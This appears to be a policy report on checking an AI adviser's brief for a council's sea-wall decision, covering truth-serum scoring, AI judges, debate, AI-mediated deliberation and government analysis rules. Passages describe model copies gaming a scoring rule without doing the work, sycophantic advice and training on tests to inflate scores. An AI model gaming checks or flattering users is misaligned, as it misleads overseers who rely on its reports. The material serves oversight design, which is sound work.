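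On a set of exam questions, the second model's surprise separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. The second model did not have to be more capable, which suggests that the benefit came from its different background. But on some factual questions, the first model's uncertainty worked better. All the models were small, and all the questions had known answers.

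Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share training data, because models that learned from the same websites may repeat the same mistake. If two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions, and 94% of their shared answers are right. If they both repeat the same source on half of the questions, they agree on 84%, but only 86% of their shared answers are right. If they always repeat the same source, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, no better than one model alone. For models of a given accuracy, more frequent agreement therefore makes each agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right.

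An overseer can estimate how much two models' errors overlap by counting how often both give the same wrong answer to questions with known answers. Giving the models different evidence, such as tide records to one and insurance claims to the other, also helps. Neither step would reveal a mistake that appears in everything written about the town.

### Scoring people by one another's answers

Economists have designed payments that reward honest answers when nobody can check them. The basic method, peer prediction, treats one person's report as a forecast of another's. Suppose two inspectors examine the sea wall separately. The council knows from past work that when one finds cracks, the other does too 80% of the time, and when one finds none, the other finds cracks 20% of the time.

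If the first inspector reports cracks, the council records an 80% forecast that the second will too. It then pays the first inspector according to the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the second inspector's actual report. An inspector who saw cracks can expect a score of $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2$, or about −0.50, for reporting them. Reporting a sound wall would lower the forecast to 20% and the expected score to $0.8\ln0.2+0.2\ln0.8$, or about −1.33. An honest report therefore has the higher expected score, as long as the other inspector is honest too.

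The council needs to know those percentages beforehand. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, removed this requirement by asking each person two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? Someone who chooses answer $k$ receives

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}+\alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of people who chose answer $j$, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer $k$, and $y_j$ is this person's prediction for answer $j$. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second penalises inaccurate predictions, weighted by $\alpha$.

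Suppose the council asks homeowners whether they would accept a buyout at the market price. If 40% say yes and the typical prediction was 25%, each yes scores $\ln(0.40/0.25)=\ln1.6$, or 0.47. If the typical prediction for no was 75%, each no scores $\ln(0.60/0.75)$, or −0.22. A homeowner who would accept tends to treat her own view as evidence that some neighbours feel the same. She therefore expects yes to be more common than the town predicts, so yes is her best answer.

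There is some evidence that the method changes what people admit. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists. Those told that a charity donation would depend on their truthfulness, as measured by this scoring rule, admitted to more questionable practices, especially the less defensible ones. But a small reward won't persuade a homeowner to give up a bluff that could add thousands of pounds to a buyout.

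The theory assumes many respondents who start from similar background beliefs, form their opinions from separate evidence and don't coordinate. A hundred copies of one AI model break these assumptions because they have the same training, so the council would in effect ask one respondent a hundred times. If 90% of the copies recommend retreat and their typical prediction was 60%, retreat scores $\ln1.5$, or about 0.41, but this shows only that the model underestimated how alike its copies are.

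Training copies to maximise the score could make this worse. If all of them answered "retreat" while predicting that only 10% would, each would score $\ln10 = 2.30$ on the first term and lose $2.30\alpha$ on the second. With $\alpha=0.5$, every copy would gain 1.15 without examining the sea wall. Setting $\alpha=1$ would remove that gain, but the copies would still not be independent.

Even with suitable respondents, these methods reward sincerity, not truth. The physicists who believed in the aether could have scored well.

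### Predicting another group's judgement

Reciprocal scoring applies a similar idea to forecasts that nobody can check. Karger and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed it for questions about the distant future and about policies that nobody will try. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately, and each person tries to predict the other group's median answer. If forecaster $i$ in group A answers $f_i$ and group B's median is $m_B$, the score could be

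$$-(f_i-m_B)^2.$$

Suppose the question is how much damage the town would suffer with a higher wall, which it will never build. Forecasters in group A try to predict group B's median answer. They expect group B to study the question carefully, so their best approach is usually to do the same. If group B's median is £70 million, a forecast of £80 million scores better than one of £100 million.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that had answers. Forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes. The researchers also used the method to estimate how different policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The accuracy result is encouraging, but the test covered only questions that could be resolved, and the method may do worse where evidence is thinner.

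The scoring also discourages people from using knowledge they think others lack. A fisherman who knows that the harbour gauge misses the worst surges might put the yearly flood risk at 2%. If he expects the other group to rely on the gauge and say 1%, he will score best by saying 1% too. Letting the groups share evidence, but not their estimates, before they forecast would reduce this problem.

With AI forecasters, the two groups need different models and preferably different documents, since copies could predict each other's mistakes.

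### Waiting, or going back in time

Some of the adviser's claims will eventually have a ground truth. If the adviser forecasts next month's highest tide, this winter's repair bill and the number of homeowners who will answer a survey, the council can check all three within a year. Yuan and colleagues describe the best AI forecasting systems as competitive with expert human forecasters, which supports using them on such questions.

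That record can't show how well the adviser forecasts the next fifty years. Yuan and colleagues' test questions came out between May and July 2026, and their paper appeared in November, so the results cover at most about six months. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 consistency checks on events up to 2028. Once those events have happened, researchers can check whether the most consistent models were also the most accurate several years ahead.

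Backtesting avoids the wait by asking for advice on a past decision, using only what people knew then. An overseer could give an AI adviser the Ministry of Agriculture's data from June 1986 and ask how long the Cumbrian sheep would stay contaminated. But the case is probably in the model's training data, so a correct warning that three weeks is far too short may come from the recorded outcome rather than from analysis of the difference between clay and peat.

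Yuan and colleagues guarded against this by using only questions published after GPT-5.1's training data ended, and by restricting the model's news searches to articles published before each question. Paleka and colleagues note that developers often do not say clearly what their training data contains. A council could test for leaks by asking the model to identify a disguised case before it gives advice, and discarding the case if the model succeeds. But a model may have learned from a case even if it fails to name it.

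Excluding old cases removes most of the decisions whose long-term results are known. Even a perfect backtest could test only the adviser's forecasts, such as how long the caesium would last. It could not show whether shoppers would have stopped buying lamb if the government had lifted the restrictions in 1997.

### Rubrics and AI judges

A rubric lists what good work should contain and gives points for each item. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, five experts rated each of 240 recommendations about care homes, fostering and child protection. Their criteria, each scored from 1 to 3, included fluency, coherence and relevance to the evidence. The study found discrepancies between the experts' ratings, an AI judge's ratings and measures of similarity to human-written recommendations. Like the retired officials who rated briefing notes, the experts could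 judge the text but not whether the advice would work.

AI judges make it easy to apply a rubric to thousands of briefs, but their scores need checking. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that the AI judges it tried did not agree reliably on subjective properties of political answers. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites evidence that such judges agree well with human preferences overall but can favour an answer because of its position or length. Swapping the order of two briefs and scoring them again would expose position bias.

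Training a model on a rubric can raise its score without improving what the rubric is supposed to measure. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on its own scoring of moral arguments. When testers reversed the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas, the original model changed its verdict in 14.3% of cases and the trained model in 6.6%. The share of indirect answers in conversations also fell, from 25.5% to 6.2%. A busy councillor might well prefer the trained model because its answers are more consistent and direct.

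However, the model's moral judgement did not improve in the same way. In 44% of cases, it sided with the person telling the story, no matter which of the two people told it. The greater consistency also didn't require training. Showing the model a few arbitrary examples cut its changes of verdict to 4.3%, but did little to stop it from siding with the storyteller.

Developers train on this kind of test. OpenAI built its bias evaluation to "test and train" its models, and *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) trained a model to treat mirrored political subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, alike. This training may improve the models, but once a model has trained on a test, a higher score is weaker evidence of general even-handedness. An overseer therefore needs some tests that the developer hasn't trained on.

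Random checks are harder to prepare for than a fixed rubric. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang and colleagues propose that a person accept a claim only after it passes enough small checks, each with a known chance of exposing an error. Suppose the sea-wall brief makes hundreds of factual claims and one in ten is false. If a reviewer checked ten claims at random, all ten would be true about 35% of the time. With 29 claims, that would happen about 5% of the time.

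More checks also create more chances to reject a good brief. If a checker wrongly fails 2% of true claims and the council rejects a brief for any failure, 29 checks would lead it to reject a flawless brief about 44% of the time. The council would do better to recheck each failure before deciding. Zhang and colleagues limit their method to statements that are definitely true or false, so it can't test how much weight the brief gives to future residents.

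### An adviser that passes every test

An overseer usually learns more when an adviser fails these tests than when it passes. Suppose half of all advisers are sound, and 95% of sound advisers pass a set of tests, but so do 80% of unsound ones. An adviser that passes then has a 54% chance of being sound, barely above the initial 50%, while one that fails has a 20% chance.

An adviser that underestimates flood risk because it relies on the sheltered harbour gauge could pass all of these tests. Its estimates would agree with one another, and it could describe the wall's supporters and opponents fairly. Other models would give the same flood risk if they had read the same reports, and careful forecasters would predict that figure. Experts using a rubric would find sixty years of data and a standard method. The error might go unnoticed for decades unless someone compared the gauge with the water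 at the wall, or asked a person who had watched the water in both places.

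## Can AI help many more people take part in the review?

The council may have to ask thousands of people to find the one resident who has watched the water at both the harbour and the sea wall. Careful discussions rarely include that many people. A citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people discuss a public question, typically has 50 to 200 members, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). Consultation can also be slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts, patients and advocates reworked the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. The new rules won wide praise, but the process took 20 years.

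A process can include many people, give them an equal say or have them think the issue through, but it struggles to do all three. The political scientist James Fishkin calls this a trilemma. Researchers have tried to make it easier to do all three by having AI draft what a group agrees on, or speak for people who are absent.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It works like this:

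1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if in an election and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. The people rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner. The system then drafts revised statements, which they rank again.

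The voting rule stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. If three almost identical drafts favour retreat and one favours the wall, the supporters of retreat lose nothing by dividing among the three.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were group members with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals, and the comparison left out the criticism stage. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but did not rate the two significantly differently on how fairly they summarised the opinions.

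The criticisms made a difference. People preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They also ranked revisions that used their criticisms above revisions by a version of the machine that was not given them. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view. The first statements gave that view a weight of 29%, and the revised statements gave it 36%.

Views within groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, and it rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one such switch for every five groups. Agreement did not rise among people who only read one another's opinions.

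Reviewers of an AI adviser may not want agreement, though. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted deliberation steered towards consensus. The objection matters more when the group's job is to find mistakes. A system that looks for widely acceptable statements may drop an unfamiliar claim that only the fisherman makes, even if it is true.

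It may also favour vague statements. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of combining opinions on a public website where AI agents debate for their users. Two AI judges gave the most representative method 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how directly a policymaker could act on its statements. A request to "be specific" scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the resulting statements represented the agents' views less well. A reviewing group could avoid some of this vagueness by asking for a statement of where its members disagree, which the Habermas Machine's designers also regard as a form of common ground.

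In one local trial, more than 1,200 residents of Camden, in London, answered a question about adult social care in the first phase of an AI-supported consultation, according to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. But AI may put off some of the people a council most needs to hear from. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, which found that they were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it. The effect was strongest among people sceptical of AI, who might be the keenest critics of an AI adviser.

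### Agents that speak for people

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write, read and rank. In the Google DeepMind study *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tried to remove most of that work. A "pluralistic agent" is an AI agent that interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Every agent sends one message per round, and after each round another AI system revises a draft of the policy.

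The researchers recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 746. Each person tried three processes in random order, on different topics in AI policy. Each time, they divided a budget among four priorities. For deepfakes, for example, the priorities were better detection, public education, penalties for posting deepfakes and a right to have them removed.

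| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person debated with four AI agents playing other members of the public | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An agent interviewed the person, then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One AI system interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that pluralistic agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between direct discussion and pluralistic agents.

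The 68% comes from a questionnaire that people filled in after each process, where pluralistic agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. When people rated the three processes side by side at the end, the figures were 0.33 and 0.57, so the agents closed 58% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. On ratings given during the processes, they closed only 40%. People consistently preferred an agent to the single AI, but how close the agents came to direct discussion depended on when people gave their ratings.

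"Direct discussion" also meant talking to four AI systems, so the study cannot show how using an agent compares with talking to a room full of neighbours. When the researchers asked people to compare the two, opinion was evenly split.

Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt theirs had been "steamrolled". People's preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points during direct discussion and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. So people still reconsidered when represented by an agent, although the study cannot show whether their new budgets were better.

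### How an agent gains influence

Before involving people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 deliberations in which AI agents represented simulated members of the public. They measured influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one the represented person wanted. If the person wanted to give priority $i$ a share of $b_i$ per cent and the group gave it $g_i$, the similarity is

$$100-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4}|b_i-g_i|.$$

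Someone who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 but got four equal shares of 25 would score 80.

Agents had more influence if they spoke later or were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their person's wishes in numbers. Telling agents to use structured logic instead of personal stories made no significant difference. The same pattern appeared in a second set of 6,000 deliberations, in which all the agents ran on Google's Gemini models. The table shows the size of each effect in the second set. The figures for length and cooperation extend the measured trend across the full range of instructions.

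| Change | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the group at all | 6.2 |
| About 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Stating wishes in numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |

An agent's verbosity thus mattered about half as much as being represented at all. Residents who learned this would have good reason to ask for a long-winded, stubborn agent, and participants with less cooperative agents did like the process better relative to direct discussion. A council could set a word limit and rotate the speaking order. It would be harder to stop people from asking for stubborn agents, because some residents care more than others and want an agent that won't compromise.

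An agent's influence also depended on its model. In the main experiment, agents using Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those using Mistral Large the least. Running every agent on the same model would remove that advantage, but it would also give every resident's representative the same blind spots.

### When AI helps to oversee AI

Those blind spots matter because the residents are supposed to be checking an AI adviser. If the residents' agents and the AI system that summarises their debate draw on the same documents as the adviser, all of them may accept its 1% flood estimate. The council could mistake their agreement for approval by a thousand residents.

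Some evidence suggests that agents fall back on their models' default answers. On the Habermolt website, agents often wrote opinions from stored notes about their users. These opinions had an average similarity of 0.745, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who chose interviews may have differed from those who didn't.

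In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call the supervision of mass deliberation a scalable-oversight problem. Nobody can easily tell whether an AI summary of 1,000 opinions is faithful or includes invented ones. They suggest two remedies from AI safety research, AI-written criticism and splitting the task into parts that people can check.

The paper cites earlier research in which AI critics helped people find more flaws in summaries. But the critics' overall verdicts are less dependable. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared AI ratings of such summaries with ratings by members of the public and found correlations no higher than 0.4. A small model trained on people's ratings reached about 0.48. Each rating came from only one person, so even an excellent judge would have fallen well short of 1. Still, a council should prefer a critic that points out specific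 flaws to one that gives the summary eight out of ten, because an official can check in a minute whether the summary omits, say, comment 412.

Tessler and colleagues imagine splitting the task by seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The Habermas Machine writes a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for everybody. That makes 111 statements, but each resident could follow their own view through just three.

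This suits the problem because residents know better than anyone whether a statement includes what they said. Small batches may not reduce quality much either. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, summaries stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions. All the models tested also represented minority opinions less well than other opinions when they summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs. The Habermas Machine's generous treatment of minorities in groups of five may therefore not carry over to larger groups.

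Knowledge that few people have could get lost before it reaches the council. If each of the three rounds has an 80% chance of keeping the fisherman's remark about the gauge, the remark gets through only about half the time. He could find out which round dropped it, but only if he checked. On Habermolt, only 8 of 91 users corrected an opinion that an agent had submitted for them, despite weekly emails asking them to check. Some may have had nothing to correct, but a council can't assume that everyone who doesn't respond approves.

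Neither remedy helps if the fisherman never mentions the gauge. In a trial in Kirklees, in northern England, AI assistants with local knowledge improved the quality of citizens' policy suggestions by about 37%, according to the University of Leeds' *Launch of report on AI-assisted local mini-publics on climate change*. But the assistants may also have made people less confident in their own experience. The council should therefore record what residents know before they read the brief or talk to an AI assistant, and have a person follow up any remark that contradicts the adviser's data.

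### An AI adviser for every representative

*Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) proposes giving AI advisers to elected representatives instead. An assembly of several hundred members would consult AI systems in place of human experts, then debate and vote without the AI systems. Each member could question an adviser privately, at any hour, and ask for an explanation in plain language. Human experts have less time and often stay within their own discipline.

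The plan relies on debate and voting to catch bad advice. In debate, members have to give reasons, which can expose invented facts and hidden value judgements. Voting can then cancel out many of the remaining errors if they are independent. Suppose each of 101 members has a 60% chance of being right about a factual question. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all accept the answer of one model that is right 60% of the time, the majority will be no more accurate than the model.

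Špecián expects errors that survive debate to be mostly random and specific to individual members. This is the weakest part of the argument, because members who consult the same model will tend to share its mistakes, and even models from different developers often agree. Private consultation can also reinforce what each member already believes if the adviser is sycophantic. Members' errors would then differ by party, and would cancel only if the parties happened to balance.

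The proposal includes further safeguards, such as using several models, having them debate, and attaching dissenting opinions to their advice. Dissents would probably help most with choices that have no right answer, such as the discount rate.

Enríquez and colleagues want to keep AI away from formal decisions and use it to support public discussion. They disagree with Špecián less than it sounds, since both leave the reasoning and the final decision to people.

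### Acceptance and accuracy

Here, a decision is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it because the right people made it fairly. A legitimate decision can still rest on a mistake. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that citizens accept unwelcome outcomes more readily when they believe the process was fair and inclusive. This is a strong reason to include more people in reviewing choices such as how much the town owes future residents, where nobody has a known correct answer to check against and a fair procedure may be the best anyone can offer.

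A virtual citizens' assembly run with the Habermas Machine shows the appeal and the limits of this argument. A representative group of 200 people used the machine to discuss nine issues in three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements had caused such shifts. But the group heard no expert testimony and the machine does not check facts, so, as its designers acknowledge, ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

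Satisfaction is an even weaker sign of good advice. Enríquez and colleagues warn that people may prefer agreement to challenge, and people tend to see a chatbot that shares their views as unbiased. In Anthis and colleagues' first simulations, agents wrote rules for groups of AI systems, and every debate ended as early as it could because the agents already agreed. The simulated people gave their own group's rules 4.65 out of 5 for representing their views, but they also gave 3.97 to the rules of groups they had not been in, so a high score was easy to get.

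The council could test whether residents who are satisfied with their review also catch errors. It could give some groups a practice brief with a planted error, such as a flood estimate from the wrong gauge, give other groups a corrected version, and tell everyone about the error afterwards. If the groups that missed the error were as satisfied as the groups that caught it, the council would know not to treat satisfaction as evidence that the flood estimate is right.

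## How do the approaches compare, and how could one office combine them?

An office can test how well residents catch mistakes by planting an error in a practice brief. It also has to decide when to rely on residents and when to use another approach, such as applying the standards of professional policy analysis, staging a debate between AI systems, splitting the brief into parts and checking each one (decomposition), or running tests that need no answer key.

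| | Extended peer review | Policy-analysis practice | Debate | Decomposition | Tests without an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Advice good enough for the decision | A sound, documented argument | The judge sides with the more truthful debater | Each part is right and the parts combine correctly | Answers are consistent and even-handed, or later events confirm them |
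| Who judges | Experts from several fields, affected people and other laypeople | Professional reviewers and the client | A person or a weaker AI system | A different checker for each part | A formula, a grader or other forecasters |
| What it assumes | Reviewers can tell useful knowledge from special pleading | Careful work tends to give better advice | Lies are harder to defend than to refute | The parts are easier to judge than the whole | Errors show up as contradictions, disagreement or bad forecasts |
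| Main cost | Months, and residents' time | Skilled staff | Computing, and a judge's attention | Planning the split, and many small checks | Writing new tests as developers train on old ones |
| What it catches best | Missing options and wrong local data | Hidden assumptions and fragile conclusions | A false step that an opponent can point to | False or unsupported single claims | Contradictions and lopsided treatment |
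| What it misses | Assumptions that everyone in the room accepts | Habits of the whole profession | Flaws that neither debater can find, and the judge's own biases | Links between parts, and questions nobody asked | Any error that all the answers share |

Most errors in the last row are ones that all participants share, so a second approach helps most when it brings in different people or different evidence.

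The burden also falls on different people. A debate takes computing time and perhaps an hour of a judge's time, while a public review takes up residents' evenings. An office that considers only its own spending may choose debate even where residents would catch more problems.

### One right answer or several?

Research on scalable oversight usually assumes that a question has a right answer and that a better procedure would bring the judge closer to it. Funtowicz and Ravetz think a policy question can have several legitimate answers, because people with different values and different things to lose can each defend their own. They want advice that is fit for use.

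These starting points can lead to opposite instructions for an overseer. Suppose Alice and Bob have debated the discount rate for an hour, and the judge finds both 1% and 3% reasonable. Under the rules of debate, the judge must name a winner, but in an extended review the judge would report both rates, explain who favours each and why, and leave the question open.

The instructions also conflict when someone raises a new point. If a resident interrupts a debate about one narrow claim to ask about restoring the dunes, the judge should carry on, because the dunes have no bearing on that claim. If the resident asks the same question during an extended review, the chair should stop and discuss it.

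Disagreement among the judges also means different things in different approaches. In debate it may be noise, which organisers can reduce by asking more people, but in an extended review the council needs to know about a split between homeowners and renters.

Part of this conflict arises because Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, and a system would learn nothing from a judge who always declared a draw. A council isn't training a system, so it can use two debaters to find the weak points in a brief and ignore who won.

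The council still has to decide, because leaving the old wall alone is also a choice. Funtowicz and Ravetz accept this, since their definition of post-normal science includes urgency. Councillors could vote seven to five for staged retreat and record that both discount rates were defensible, leaving open the question of what the town owes future residents.

Neither starting point suits a whole brief. The question of what the wall will cost has a right answer. Some philosophers think the question of how much we owe future people does too, but even if they are correct, nobody can prove the answer in a way the other side must accept. The council needs a procedure that works whether or not such an answer exists.

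The hardest claims are those where people disagree about whether something is a technical fact or a choice, such as the size of the areas over which scientists described contamination after Chernobyl. Treating that size as a technical fact takes a choice away from the farmers, but an overseer who treats every disputed fact as a choice will end up letting councillors vote on things that can be measured, such as the height of the tide. It often helps to measure how much contamination varies from farm to farm, then treat how much of that variation a map may leave out as a separate choice.

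In practice, the two traditions have much in common. In both, someone with a motive to find faults attacks the brief. Both require the adviser to state its assumptions, because neither a rival debater nor a fisherman can challenge an assumption they don't know about. Both also call for an answer to every serious objection. A debater who ignores one will probably lose, and the IPCC's climate report authors have to address reviewers' comments. An office can adopt all of these practices without deciding whether its question has one right answer.

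### What official rules already cover

British guidance on government analysis uses a definition of quality close to the post-normal one. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) defines good analysis as fit for the purpose it was commissioned to meet. It separates verification, which checks that the work meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the work suits its intended use. A flood model could pass verification and fail validation if it correctly predicts the water level in the harbour, as specified, but the council needs the level at the sea wall.

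The guide divides responsibility among four roles:

- The commissioner asks for the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose.
- The analyst designs the work and carries it out.
- The assurer checks it independently.
- The approver confirms that the checking was adequate.

A team can fill any of these roles, but one individual has to be accountable for each. On a small job, one person may hold several roles, but nobody may be both analyst and assurer. An AI adviser can do much of the analyst's work, but a person still has to be accountable for it. If a second copy of the same model acted as assurer, the two roles would be separate in name only, because the copies are likely to share mistakes.

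Analysts should also keep an assumptions log that records each assumption's likely effect and reliability, who made it and why, and who signed it off. This would be especially useful with an AI adviser. If the log shows that the model chose a 1% discount rate by itself, a named official has to adopt or replace that rate.

The guide covers the problem of the harbour gauge under the term "surrogate data", which means measurements of something related to what the analyst needs, or of the same thing under different conditions. Analysts should explore how much the substitution matters and record their decision for the assurer to check. That would help the town only if somebody realised the harbour was a poor substitute for the beach.

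The advice on AI is less helpful for contested questions. One suggested way to test a pre-trained generative model is to compare its output with ground truths, which would work for the price of concrete but not for the discount rate. The Government Analysis Function also wants subject experts to validate the output, and makes the approver responsible for signing off that the risks and ethical issues have been addressed.

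Guidance for officials' everyday use of AI is simpler. A draft of the Government Digital Service's *Using AI ethically and sustainably* told them to use their own judgement, be ready to explain decisions made using AI, tell people they had used it, and use it only when needed. *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the minister had the last instruction changed to encourage wider use. The new version still makes officials responsible for their content and decisions, and tells them to check for errors, bias and unfairness. On a contested question, checking for bias is hard because people disagree about what an unbiased brief would contain.

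The UK government's *Government functional standard GovS 010* also makes each organisation's accounting officer, usually its most senior official, ultimately accountable for its analysis. In *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, Romeo (2026), Britain's top civil servant, describes a principle from a 1943 court case that officials' decisions are not distinct from ministers' decisions. So if an official adopts an AI adviser's recommendation, people whom Parliament can question are still responsible for the decision.

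American federal rules focus on the product. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to include two principles in new contracts for language models. "Truth-seeking" covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into answers, unless the user asked for those judgements or can readily see them. The Department of Energy (2026) explained the requirement in a May letter on its own purchasing.

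Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts, and for the model's standing instructions for handling incomplete or contradictory information. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

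These rules have gaps. They exempt national security systems, although the Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to apply the rules to those systems where practicable. They also exempt AI that contractors use incidentally for administrative purposes, and they expire in December 2027 unless the Office extends them. More importantly for the council, a neutral product can still produce a slanted brief. If a model uses a 1% discount rate by default and no developer intended it, the neutrality principle may not apply.

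Pozniak and Sania propose rules for the work itself. They would break a foreign ministry's work into bounded tasks, each small enough to test, such as mapping the parties to a dispute, spotting signs of escalation, listing policy options, reviewing draft wording, and tracking whether states keep an agreement. Each kind of task gets a "task card" that defines the job and the conditions for testing it. Evaluators would check whether a list of options covers the trade-offs, is legally feasible, includes options that avoid escalation, and deals with a critic's objections, rather than whether it contains the "right" option. People then combine the results, and an accountable person takes back responsibility at every stage.

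### The sea-wall brief, from request to decision

The procedure below illustrates how the council could combine these approaches. Nobody has tested the full combination, and it could fail even if each part works on its own.

The council can use the four roles in the Government Analysis Function guidance, although the guidance is mainly for central government. The head of planning is the commissioner, a coastal officer is the analyst, an engineer from another council is the assurer, and the chief executive is the approver. The coastal officer directs the AI adviser, which does not sign off any of the work.

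1. Before anyone consults the AI adviser, the head of planning holds an open meeting. Residents say which options they want compared and what they know about the beach. The fisherman's remark about the gauge goes on record here.
2. Councillors fix the time horizon, the people whose losses count, and a range of discount rates to test.
3. The coastal officer writes a task card for each part of the brief. Two models from different developers then do the work separately, and the officer keeps the prompts and every run.
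4. The coastal officer chooses one version to review and sorts its claims into five kinds. The assurer checks the sorting, and each kind of claim goes to a different check.
5. The head of planning combines the checked results into a short summary before reading the adviser's own recommendation.
6. Residents review the brief and the summary, which stay unchanged while they do so. The head of planning accepts or rejects each objection in writing, then lists every resulting change.
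7. The chief executive confirms that the checks took place, and the councillors vote.

The table shows the checks in steps 4 and 6.

| Kind of claim | Example | Check | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | The wall would cost £40 million | Contractors' quotes, plus random checks on the brief's other facts | The assurer |
| Settled by time | A flood has a 1% chance each year | Pedigree scores, a temporary gauge at the wall, and a record of the adviser's short-term forecasts | The assurer, with a date for checking again |
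| Never observable | What the town would lose behind a higher wall if it retreats instead | A debate between the two models, judged by a hydrologist | The hydrologist, who gives a range |
| Value weight | How much future losses count | The discount rate at which the better option changes | Councillors, by vote |
| Framing | Which options to compare | Extended peer review | The head of planning, who answers each proposed addition |

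The council uses debate to improve the evidence for the claim that nobody can observe, without asking for a winner. Suppose Alice bases her estimate of the losses on a town that built a similar wall and suffered £30 million of damage. Bob finds that the other town's wall stands on rock, while this one stands on sand. The hydrologist might then widen the range from £20–40 million to £20–70 million. The published experiments on debate used questions with known answers, so the council should treat this range as an expert's opinion, revised after a challenge.

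Each signature covers something the signer can know. The assurer can confirm that the quotes are real, and the chief executive can confirm that the residents received replies. The councillors take responsibility for choosing retreat and give their reasons, but nobody signs a statement that it is the right answer.

Practice briefs with planted errors could test some of these checks too. Britain's energy department already uses a sabotaged model to train people in quality assurance, according to the Government Analysis Function.

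The council also needs a way to notice if the decision is going badly. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in England and Wales, which supervises offenders in the community. From 2014 the Ministry of Justice gave low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies and tied their pay to reoffending. The reoffending figures took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers another £467 million.

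Gilbert thinks the deeper problem was the lack of an early signal that would have prompted someone to intervene. The council could write such signals into its decision, for example by agreeing to reopen the question if few homeowners accept a buyout within two years, if displaced renters cannot find homes nearby, or if the new gauge shows much higher surges than the harbour gauge. It should also set an expiry date for the brief, after which nobody may rely on it without a fresh review.

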